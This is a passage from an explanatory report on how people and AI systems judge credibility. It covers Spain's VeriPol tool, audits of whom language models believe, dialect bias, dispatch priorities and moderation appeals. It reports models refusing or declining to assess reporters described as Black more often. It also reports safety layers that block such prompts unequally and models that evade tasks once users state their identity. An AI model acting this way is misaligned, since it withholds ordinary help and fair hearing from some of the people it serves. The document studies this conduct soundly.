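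The comparison is less favourable to VeriPol than it looks, because a third officer supplied the answers used for scoring. Over two years, this officer sorted the reports into true and false, setting aside many whose classification was uncertain. VeriPol was then tested on the clear cases that remained. Unlike the two human readers, it had been trained on the officer's other labels. Like the model in Leila's office, it could therefore score well by reproducing any unfounded suspicions behind those labels.

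The developers also needed an estimate of how many reports are false. Police had proved 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015, but more than 80% of cases were still unsolved. The developers therefore based their estimate on the police department most successful at exposing false reports. The share there was nearly 58%, and they took about 57% as a rough national figure. Lucía Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia report, objected to this starting point, according to Civio. The department may have been unusually skilled, received unusually many false reports, or pressed complainants unusually hard.

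The share of VeriPol's flags that fall on honest victims depends heavily on how many reports are false. If the laboratory error rates hold, that share is about 7% when 57% of reports are false and 72% when 3.98% are. The true rate of false reports probably lies between the two, but an officer who sees only the advertised accuracy of "more than 90%" cannot tell how likely a flag is to be wrong.

Police piloted VeriPol in Málaga and Murcia in June 2017. Civio, citing the developers' article, says that the complainant ended up confessing in 83.54% of the reports VeriPol identified as false. Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* makes a weaker claim, that police questioned the complainants further and closed around 83% of the cases. Even the confession figure is imperfect evidence of VeriPol's accuracy, because the software's flag prompted the questioning.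 Most people who confessed had probably lied, but some people confess falsely under pressure, as Juan Rivera did, and a robbery victim who wants to go home has a reason to withdraw a true complaint.

VeriPol behaved differently in wider use than in the laboratory. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one complaint in 20, which would be about 2,500 of the 49,702 reports it processed in 2019. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of true reports, as in the developers' tests, true reports alone would have produced more than 4,000 flags. Perhaps the police used a stricter threshold, or everyday reports differed from the training sample. Either way, the published error rates don't describe the tool as police used it, and its wrongful disbelief rate in that setting is unknown.

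The words "lawyer", "insurance", "back", "helmet" and "iPhone" raised the estimated probability that a report was false, while more detail generally lowered it. Someone robbed of an iPhone from behind by a man in a motorcycle helmet would naturally use the last three words and could give few details of his face.

Critics have also worried about particular groups. Eticas Foundation's *VeriPol* suggests that the system's use of grammar could count against less educated or non-native speakers. According to the University of Valencia report, the system ignored language differences across Spain. As a precaution, the developers removed the names of provinces and regions, because police forces differed in how many false reports they detected. But they trained the tool on anonymised text with no personal information, so nobody could tell from that text alone whether the tool disbelieved immigrants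 more often. Any such gap might also have come from the officers' summaries, because officers rewrote each complaint in their own words and learned in training to write in a way the software could process.

Police use of VeriPol had fallen sharply well before the program ended. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many colleagues had no proper training and that some found the system hardly accurate. In 2022, police ran only 3,762 reports through it and concluded that 511 (14%) were false, compared with 5% in 2019. The share may have risen because officers had begun to use VeriPol only on complainants they already doubted.

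VeriPol's last day of use was 21 October 2024. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) attributes the decision to stop using it to changes in EU regulation, whereas the Interior Ministry cited the tool's lack of validity in court. The two explanations may be connected, since the EU's AI Act, published three months earlier, classes polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk. The ministry refused to tell Civio how many reports VeriPol had labelled false.

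## Do language models believe some people less than others?

The lie-detection studies counted how often language models disbelieved honest people, but not which people they disbelieved. In October 2026, Arnold and colleagues used a guessing game to run a matched audit of whom models believe. One model often ignored reports from people described as Black, but when it did assess their reports, it trusted them slightly more than those from white people. Most of the other models had no clear gap, or a small one in the other direction.

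### The two-urn game

Two urns contain red and blue chips. In the red urn, 70% of the chips are red, and in the blue urn, 70% are blue. The model has to judge which urn chips are being drawn from. It is told how likely each urn was at the start and is shown one chip. Another participant, the reporter, then privately draws a chip from the same urn and announces its colour. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't given that figure. It has to rate the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1, explain the rating in two or three sentences, and then update its estimate about the urn.

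The researchers varied how they described the reporter, who might be "another participant", a Black male professor or a left-handed person. They drew the chips and reports at random, regardless of the description.

How far a report should move the model depends on the share *p* of red chips in the red urn and the reporter's reliability *q*. If the urn is red, a red report can come from a red chip truthfully reported, which has probability *pq*, or from a blue chip misreported, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The same reasoning for the blue urn gives (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*). Dividing the first total by the second gives the report's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the urn is red than if it is blue:

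likelihood ratio = [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

Arnold and colleagues define a report's worth as the logarithm of this ratio. The table shows the effect of a red report when *p* is 0.7 and the two urns start out equally likely.

| Reliability the model states | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the red urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.63 | 62% |
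| 0.6 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |

When a model states a reliability of 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal one half, whatever the value of *p*. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the model's estimate is the same as if the reporter had said nothing.

Arnold and colleagues therefore treat an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter, which means setting the report aside as uninformative rather than giving it more or less trust. The models' answers support this distinction, because many were exactly 0.5 but no more than 1.4% fell between 0.5 and 0.6 in any configuration. If 0.5 simply expressed the strongest suspicion, some answers should fall slightly above it.

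The experiment used 22 descriptions of the participant. One gave no details, and four mentioned something irrelevant, such as being tall. Nine used a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality, and eight combined Black or white with male or female and with professor or elementary-school pupil. Arnold and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran four of the models at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, which made ten configurations. Each configuration played 30 sessions per description in English, for a total of 6,600. The four OpenAI configurations also played 2,760 sessions in Spanish.

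### Ignored more often, trusted slightly more

The clearest gap appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, at high effort. It declined to assess Black-described reporters in 69 of 150 sessions (46%) and white-described reporters in 13 of 150 (9%). When it did assess them, it gave the Black-described reporters an average reliability of 0.85 and the white-described ones 0.81. Counting each decline as 0.5, the overall averages are:

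Black-described: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

white-described: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

Before rounding, the difference is −0.094, which Arnold and colleagues call the naive gap. It combines two opposing effects. Declines lowered the average for Black-described reporters by 0.162 and for white-described ones by 0.027, a difference of 0.135. Luna's greater trust in the Black-described reporters when it did assess them offsets about 0.04 of that difference.

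An auditor who discarded the declined sessions, as auditors commonly do with refusals, would conclude that Luna slightly favours Black speakers. Averaging over all sessions can also hide the problem. Luna declined the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white male professor in 10%, but both averaged 0.77. It declined the Black schoolboy in 77% of sessions and the white schoolboy in 17%, compared with 13% for the undescribed participant.

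The reporters were truthful 80% of the time, so each decline is a credibility deficit of 0.3. Luna's slightly generous rating of one reporter does not help another reporter of the same race whose word it ignores.

The other models behaved quite differently.

| Model and effort | Declined, Black / white | Reliability when assessed, Black / white | Naive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
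| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% / 13% | 0.79 / 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% / 0% | 0.92 / 0.89 | +0.033 |
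| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

Claude Opus 5 never ignored a reporter in 1,320 sessions. It trusted all reporters more than was warranted, and those described as Black the most. GPT-5.6 Terra either ignored a reporter or trusted them completely, and it ignored reporters described as white more often. Its 12-point gap at low effort is only about two standard errors, so chance may explain some of it. Haiku ignored roughly three-quarters of both groups. But when the only descriptor was the word "Black" or "white", it ignored "a Black participant" in 90% of sessions and "a white participant" in 70%. A separate run gave 87% and 50%.

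Claude Fable 5.1, the tenth configuration, is missing from the table because it answered too rarely. In 54% of its sessions, a safety layer blocked the prompt before the model wrote anything. It blocked 66% of reports from Black-described reporters and 41% of those from white-described reporters. The difference is in the same direction as in Luna, but here the model never assessed the blocked reports.

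### Why a model might ignore a report

Arnold and colleagues blame the training that developers use to prevent discrimination. A model that has learned not to judge people by race can comply by ignoring the person's race but still using their report, or by ignoring both, which ensures that it never rates one group below another. The models' written reasons fit this explanation. In a typical response, the model wrote that "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment" and then gave a reliability of 0.5.

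The models also seem to react to particular words. When Luna declined "a Black participant" in English, it mentioned the identity in 65% of its justifications. In Spanish, the models mentioned it in 70% of the declines for *afrodescendiente* but in none of those for *negro*, though both words can describe the same person.

Other results fit less well with anti-discrimination training as the cause. Luna declined in 67% of sessions about "an Indigenous participant", more than for any other single word of this kind, but only 3% of its justifications mentioned identity. Describing the participant as left-handed or tall also raised the rate of declining, although developers don't train models to protect tall people. Nobody compared the same models before and after anti-discrimination training, so the proposed cause is an inference. The models' written reasons are weak evidence for it, because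 they gave the same reasons for answers ranging from 0.5 to 1.0.

If the explanation is right, an attempt to prevent prejudice caused these declines, so they fall outside Fricker's central case. The model proceeds as if the reporter in the game hadn't spoken. This resembles what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which nobody asks members of some group what they know.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Between low and high reasoning effort, Luna's gap in declining grew from 21 to 39 percentage points, and Sonnet's overall rate of declining rose from 8% to 23%. Terra's rate fell from 39% to 33%, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model decline more often.

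### Warnings, instructions and scoring

A developer who noticed the gap would probably try rewording the prompt first, and Arnold and colleagues tested this on Luna at low effort. Adding the warning "Their reports are not always accurate" only slightly lowered Luna's trust in the reporters it assessed, from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of Black-described reporters it declined to assess rose from 34% to 72%, and the share of white-described reporters rose from 13% to 37%. They also tried telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like anyone else. Luna then declined to assess between 63% and 93% of reporters in every group, including the group with no description.

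They had more success when they changed the game itself. The same reporter now spoke in twelve rounds, and the program scored each reliability the model stated:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. Over many rounds, a model does best under this rule by stating the reporter's true reliability.

Scoring alone made most of the models worse. When Luna was told that it would be scored but never told whether a report was true, it declined 97% to 100% of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve. This may be because an answer of 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever happens. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average if the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, but only 0.66 if the reporter is truthful half the time. A cautious player that can't find out how reliable a reporter is has good reason to stay at 0.5. Sonnet and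 Terra also declined most reporters under this rule, while Haiku declined fewer than before and Opus didn't change.

The gap closed when the program also revealed the reporter's chip after each round. Luna's stated estimate of the reporters' reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over the twelve rounds, and the difference between Black- and white-described reporters with identical records stayed within one standard error of zero throughout. Its updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of true reports plus one by the total number of reports plus two. The rule gives 1/2 with no reports and 10/13, or about 0.77, with nine true reports out of eleven.

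Arnold and colleagues ran this version on five configurations, and in four of them the racial gap was below 0.02 by the last rounds. Opus was one of the four, though it initially favored the Black-described reporter, starting at 0.90 for that reporter and 0.82 for the white-described one. It lowered both as false reports came in.

This remedy works only if a speaker makes many claims and someone can check them. In the first round, before the models had learned whether any report was true, Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined 80% to 100% of all reporters, so they initially ignored nearly everyone equally. The remedy can't help a person who tells an office one story that nobody can verify, because that person never gets past the first round.

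A good record on one subject may not help on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log in which one villager had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. All six trusted the better forecaster's new forecasts more. Five also believed this villager more about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, but hardly more about spirits as causes. If the villager attributed the forecasts to a river spirit, the models gave less weight to the same record even for natural causes. A model can therefore discount a speaker's proven accuracy because of how the speaker explains it. This may be partly reasonable, since someone who is wrong about why their forecasts succeed could be wrong about other causes.

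### Objections to the urn experiment

In the chip-colour game, nobody's benefits or liberty are at stake, and the model rates reliability with a number, which caseworkers don't ask it to do. In a real file, a person's race or age comes up as part of their story, but the game attaches it to a stranger for no apparent reason. The experiment can't rule out that a model might take this as a sign that it is being tested for bias, and answer more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. However, the artificial setting allowed Arnold and colleagues to know that every reporter should be rated 0.8.

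An answer of 0.5 may also be honest, since the model has no information about the reporter, and Laplace's rule also starts at one half. The reporter sounded doubtful too, adding "for what it's worth" and admitting to not being sure how much the chip showed. The prompt also defined 0.5 as "no information", which could have suggested the answer. This defends Haiku fairly well, because it declined to assess most people. It doesn't explain Luna's gap, because Luna had no more information about the honesty of white reporters than of Black ones, yet assessed 91% of the white reporters. When Arnold and colleagues removed the definition of 0.5, the model declined less often, but it still declined to assess 27% of Black-described reporters and 3% of white-described ones.

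How far the result generalises is harder to judge. The large gap in stated reliability comes from one model, though it recurred at both effort levels and in the unscored twelve-round version. Luna and Terra come from the same company and generation, yet they lean in opposite directions. Both companies have since released newer models, and nobody could predict their behaviour from this table.

### Other tests of belief

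Officials often have to choose between two conflicting accounts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave a similar choice to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They showed each model two tables with conflicting information about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and asked it to pick an answer. They then named a source for each table and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

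A person's gender, age or academic title made little difference, though most models slightly preferred women, older people and people with titles. The comparisons didn't include race. The kind of source mattered much more: 11 of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. This preference isn't necessarily a credibility deficit, since a civil registry probably deserves more trust than a stranger about someone's date of birth, and the invented facts had no right answer. But it suggests that a person who disputes an official record in front of such a model starts at a disadvantage, whatever group they belong to.

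Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown when it chose between facts. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore a poor way to find out which one it will favor.

Grading is also close to belief, because the grader has to decide whether an answer is right. In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) gave models identical solutions and changed only the stated identity of the student. GPT-4o's verdict on a mathematics answer varied with the student's race in 17% of cases. It also varied in 9% of cases when they only replaced the name with meaningless placeholders, so roughly half of the variation may have nothing to do with race. Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on the mathematics problems never varied with the student's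 race. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

Zhou and Di Eugenio found much larger effects when they showed a model one right and one wrong answer and made it guess which student had written each. In one set of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 attributed 82% of the correct answers to the white student. This task measures a stereotype about who tends to be right, which a model could hold and still mark students' work fairly.

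### Identity conveyed by speech

Real speakers seldom state their race before speaking, but their dialect may reveal or suggest it. Research on dialect mostly measures what a model associates with speakers or how it treats them, rather than whether it believes what they say.

Much of this research follows *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners judge the same content in two language varieties. The models they tested, the newest of which was GPT-4, read texts in African American English or standardised American English and predicted what the writer was like. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave adjectives such as "passionate" and "intelligent", but the adjectives it linked most strongly to African American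 English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, and more likely to choose the death penalty for those who had committed murder. The sentencing task assumed guilt, so it measured how the models treated speakers, not whether they believed them. Convicting someone is closer to disbelieving them, but the models were reacting to dialect in texts such as tweets, not to a defendant's answer to the charge. Hofmann and colleagues also cite a study in which people listened to a Black speaker give an alibi and rated him as less trustworthy and more criminal when he used African American English. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by giving it the same alibi in two dialects and asking how likely the alibi is to be true.

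Bias against dialect extends beyond race and beyond English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. Ten models then assigned adjectives to the two writers. On a scale where 1 means every choice followed the stereotype and 0 means no pattern, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with a lack of education. It scored 0.91 when matching the writers with jobs.

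Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were only penalising text that looked full of mistakes by scrambling letters and words in the standard German passages. For nearly every trait, the models showed less bias against the scrambled text than against real dialect. Naming the dialect usually produced even more bias than using it. Although honesty was not one of the six traits, "careless" and "uneducated" still matter for credibility, because hearers also judge whether a speaker is competent to know what they claim. But the task forced the models to divide the adjectives between two writers, so it can't show how much a model would believe either one.

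Showing a language model two dialects side by side can strengthen its bias against one of them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The gaps between the dialects were generally wider when the models saw both tweets together than when they saw each tweet alone. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured against the spread of the ratings, grew by about 52%. In some other Llama models in the study, the gaps didn't consistently widen.

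Kondapally and colleagues then trained one model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores, which narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others. The traits didn't include honesty either, but if the effect carries over to credibility, an office should be careful about asking a model to compare a complainant's account with the accused person's reply.

Stating an identity can have a different effect from sounding like a member of a group. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 failed to do the task 7.5 percentage points more often when the user introduced himself as a Black man than as a white man. As in the urn experiment, a word for race made a model less likely to engage.

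Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety filters that dialect can bypass, but their counts only partly support this. Of 1,743 failures, 38 were outright refusals, and nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The plain English request with no introduction led to 95 evasions and the one in African American English led to 116, so using the dialect didn't reduce evasions. Stating an identity seems to have increased them. The study measured whether users got help, and the users made no claims about the world for the model to judge true or false.

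Emotional tone is an even less direct measure of whether models believe people. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, had four models react to true and false headlines while playing people of different races. The models gave Black personas more negative emotions than white ones in 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons. This is a stereotype about how people feel, and the experiment doesn't test whether models believe some people less, because nobody in it makes a claim for the models to judge.

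### Advice that changes with the user

Some users reveal a lot about themselves before they ask for help. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers placed each conversation before the same new question, so only the user's earlier writing differed. Llama 3 and Qwen3 then answered questions about symptoms, legal rights, benefits, politics and salaries.

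The answers varied with the user's identity in every area. The benefits questions are the most relevant here, because the user states all the facts that decide eligibility. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified than to tell men, even though eligibility did not depend on gender. The models may have given less weight to what women and non-binary users said about their circumstances. But they may equally have accepted every fact and applied the rules differently, and it is impossible to tell which from a yes-or-no answer.

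The other differences don't consistently amount to worse treatment. The models recommended lower salaries to non-white users, by at most a little over $400, but were more likely to advise most groups of non-white users to see a doctor. It is also unclear what in the conversations led to the differences. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. The topics people chose could also have influenced the answers, independently of how they wrote.

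### Emergency calls to the police

An emergency dispatcher has to act on a stranger's word within moments. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented calls and had them choose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. They used 15 pairs of calls in both English and Mandarin, and the calls in each pair differed only in a cue about religion, gender or race. They ran each version 30 times per model, producing 19,800 outputs.

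The cues made almost no difference when the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. The average shift was 0.015 of a priority level for those calls and 0.207 for more ambiguous ones, such as a call about a man loitering near a monument. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from the ambiguous calls.

The shifts didn't consistently follow the stereotypes. When the caller reported an abandoned bag on the subway, describing the man who left it as Muslim raised the call's priority by 0.385 of a level in English. The same kind of cue lowered the priority of the call about the monument by 0.233, mainly because of a few models. The average gender effect was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the average race effect was about half as large. An agency that tested a system in only one language could therefore underestimate a bias that affects callers who use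 the other.

The audit measured urgency, and in the race and religion calls the cue described the person the caller was reporting. It therefore can't show whether the models believe Black or Muslim callers less. The race test also compared "a Black man" with no description. Without a version that mentioned a white man, we can't tell whether the priority changed because of the man's race or because the call described him at all.

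The calls about being followed home come closest to testimony, because the caller is the alleged victim and offers only their own account. The models gave female callers a higher priority than male callers with the same story, by 0.267 of a level in English and 0.368 in Mandarin. In a separate comparison, they gave English-speaking callers who said the man following them was Black a priority 0.220 of a level lower than callers who didn't describe him. Guey and colleagues suggest that training against racial bias may have overcorrected the models, but they can't confirm this from their data.

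If that is what happened, the correction reduced the help a frightened caller would get. A model might have suspected the caller of imagining a threat because of the man's race, in which case the caller suffered a credibility deficit. Or it might have believed the caller but judged the danger to be lower. An auditor could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model, for each call, how likely it is that the man really followed the caller and how dangerous the situation is if he did.

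## What is a denial worth once software has made the accusation?

The frightened caller in the dispatch audit spoke before anyone had contradicted the story. A person whom software has flagged for fraud, cheating or hate speech is answering an accusation, usually with a denial. The detective who told Trevis Williams that of course he would say it wasn't him had a point about evidence, because guilty and innocent people both deny, and a bare denial does little to tell them apart. How much anyone should believe a denial depends mostly on how reliable the accusation is.

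Moderation classifiers, AI-writing detectors and benefit-fraud systems all produce accusations. Their outputs are weighed against the accused person's denial, but none of these systems assesses whether the denial is true.

### The arithmetic of a denial

Suppose a benefits office screens 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That is 180 guilty people and 490 innocent ones, so a flagged person has about a 27% chance (180/670) of being guilty.

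The office writes to everyone it has flagged, and 99% of the innocent and 95% of the guilty deny the accusation. An innocent person is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely as a guilty one to deny it (the likelihood ratio, 0.99/0.95), so a denial lowers the probability of guilt from 27% to 26%.

A denial is almost worthless as evidence, but about three denials in four are true because the software's flag is itself weak evidence of fraud. An official who remembers that the software catches 90% of fraud but forgets how rare fraud is will reject nearly all of these denials.

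Now suppose the software wrongly flags 15% of honest claims in a second group of the same size, where fraud is just as rare.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Innocent people flagged | 490 | 1,470 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 27% | 11% |
| Share of denials that are true | 74% | 89% |

If the office tested its software on the first group, it will keep assuming 27% for everyone. It will then give a denial from the second group 74% credibility when 89% is warranted. This deficit comes from the flag. The caseworkers treat the two groups identically, so a matched audit of how they respond to denials would find nothing wrong.

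As in Leila's case, the office could find this out by investigating a sample from each group. (Equal false-flag rates are also one of the fairness measures that can conflict when base rates differ.)

Williams offered more than a denial, because the police could check his employment records. Suppose the office asks each flagged person for a similar detail that it can check, and the detail proves true for 60% of the innocent and 5% of the guilty. The likelihood ratio is now 12. In the first group, 294 innocent people and 9 guilty ones pass, so someone who passes has a 3% probability of being guilty. Most guilty people have no true detail that would clear them, and a false one may expose them.

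Innocent people differ in what they can supply. Someone paid in cash has no payslip, and someone who sublets a room may have no lease. In the first group, 171 guilty people and 196 innocent ones fail to produce a detail that checks out, so failing raises the probability of guilt to 47%. If only 20% of innocent people in another group could produce such a detail, failing should raise the probability only to 30%. An office that draws the same conclusion from every missing document will be too suspicious of the second group, even if its flags are equally accurate for both.

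The institution could often get the detail more easily than the accused person can. For example, a platform that has deleted a post usually still has a copy.

### Moderation: whose posts get flagged

The best-known evidence of unequal false flags in moderation comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues. It found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English or by people who identified as African American. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work and what followed. Part of the problem lay with the people who labelled the training data, since they called fewer tweets offensive when researchers told them the likely dialect. A later study by Sap's group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist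 beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. That is about as close as the evidence comes to tracing a machine's false flags to identity prejudice.

Newer audits show large differences between systems. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. On a set of long online comments, Google's service flagged 58% of the harmless ones, Microsoft's 20%, OpenAI's 17%, Amazon's 7.5% and Perspective API, a free tool from another Google unit, 3%. On partly machine-written statements about Jewish people, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 as toxic, although only half were. These figures concern the group a statement mentions, and the study didn't record who wrote it. People presumably mention their own group more often than others do, which would put them at greater risk of being flagged,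 but the study didn't measure this.

Reclaimed slurs are closer to the problem of testimony because a slur's meaning depends on who uses it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI models and Perspective API on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post, and a majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. No system agreed reliably with the annotators. All did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every system's agreement was at or below chance. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post.

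That last result is a little unfair to WildGuard, which was built to check requests to chatbots. The sample is also small, and several of the models are old. A more interesting limitation is that the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the community. A moderation system often lacks this information, but the author could provide it in an appeal.

Chance and Chang added a rule that reclaimed slurs are acceptable to the instructions of ShieldGemma, another moderation model. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The rule made the model more lenient in general but didn't enable it to recognise reclaimed slurs. A platform using it would leave up more posts by members of the targeted group, but also more of the abuse aimed at them.

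Platforms also can't count on better models to close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor, Tuteliq, tested five open systems on hateful statements and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

### What a user can say in an appeal, and who reads it

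A Facebook user posted a comment containing an adapted meme of a character sweating over two buttons. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons with incompatible statements, that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians had deserved it. Meta removed the comment as hate speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reversed the removal because most of its members thought the user was condemning hatred.

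The Oversight Board recommended in 2021 that users be able to explain the context of their posts when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the company added the option on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. In February 2024, users of the two platforms submitted over 7.3 million appeals, or about 250,000 a day. At two minutes each, reading one day's appeals would take more than 8,000 hours.

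Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It makes no such promise about appeals over single posts. Users have complained that even account appeals seem automatic. When Meta's Oversight Board took its first case about a banned account, it received more than 750 public comments. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board's summary, in which many commenters reported that they couldn't appeal, never got an explanation, or appeared to have lost an appeal with no human involved. People with grievances are the most likely to comment, and users can't really tell whether a person or software rejected their appeal. Still, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell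 describes constantly hearing from users who are "desperate to find a human being".

The Oversight Board upheld that ban in June 2026 because the user had posted threats against a journalist. But in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, it also asks platforms to let banned users give written reasons for an appeal, to prioritise human review in edge cases, and to disclose the role of automation. Separately, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with EU law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

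### What reversal rates reveal

Platforms often reverse their decisions when users object. The EU's Digital Services Act led to 165 million internal appeals in its first two years of application, and platforms reversed 30% of the contested decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Rates vary widely, from 46% for TikTok to 10% for YouTube in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post compiled from the platforms' official filings.

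A 30% reversal rate is compatible with a much lower error rate, because appealing takes effort and wrongly treated users are more likely to do it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so about 8 or 9% were wrong. Suppose 9 of every 100 removals are mistakes, and that 10% of wrongly treated users appeal, compared with 2% of the rest. Then about a third of the appeals will be justified. An unprompted appeal is better evidence of innocence than a denial in answer to an accusation, because fewer guilty people bother to appeal.

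This reasoning has limits. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the same half-year proved correct when checked, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights. For that to be consistent with a 46% reversal rate on appeal, wrongly treated users would have to be about 35 times as likely to complain as everyone else. The two figures may not cover the same decisions, or TikTok's routine checks may pass some decisions that its appeal reviewers would reverse.

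The choice of denominator matters too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in late 2025 at under 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta counts those posts in the hundreds of billions, and just under 0.1% of even one hundred billion would be nearly a hundred million posts.

People can be penalized for appealing. Maynard counts over 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the half-year. Many of those suspended may have been flooding the system. But if one group is falsely flagged more often, honest members of that group have more reason to complain repeatedly and could be suspended under a rule against repeated complaints.

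People in the EU can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers over 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 content removals where it could review the content. However, 72% of all its decisions were defaults, made in the user's favour because the platform never sent the content. It had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but got the content it needed to decide fewer than 150. It sided with the user in about a third of those.

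A default ruling lets the user win without anybody assessing what they said, and defaults make outside reviews look more favourable to users than they are. Maynard reports that 85.5% of decided out-of-court disputes went against the platforms, close to the rate for Appeals Centre Europe's own decisions once its defaults are included. The rulings also don't bind the platform. According to figures from another body, User Rights, discussed in DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights had recommended nearly 90% of the time, and Meta around 13%.

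The reports break these figures down by platform, policy or type of dispute, but not by the user's dialect or ethnicity. The audits suggest that some groups receive more false flags, and the transparency reports show that many appeals succeed, but together they don't show whether appeals correct the imbalance or add to it. Appeals would add to it if reviewers misread reclaimed language in the same way as the classifier.

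### Students who deny using AI

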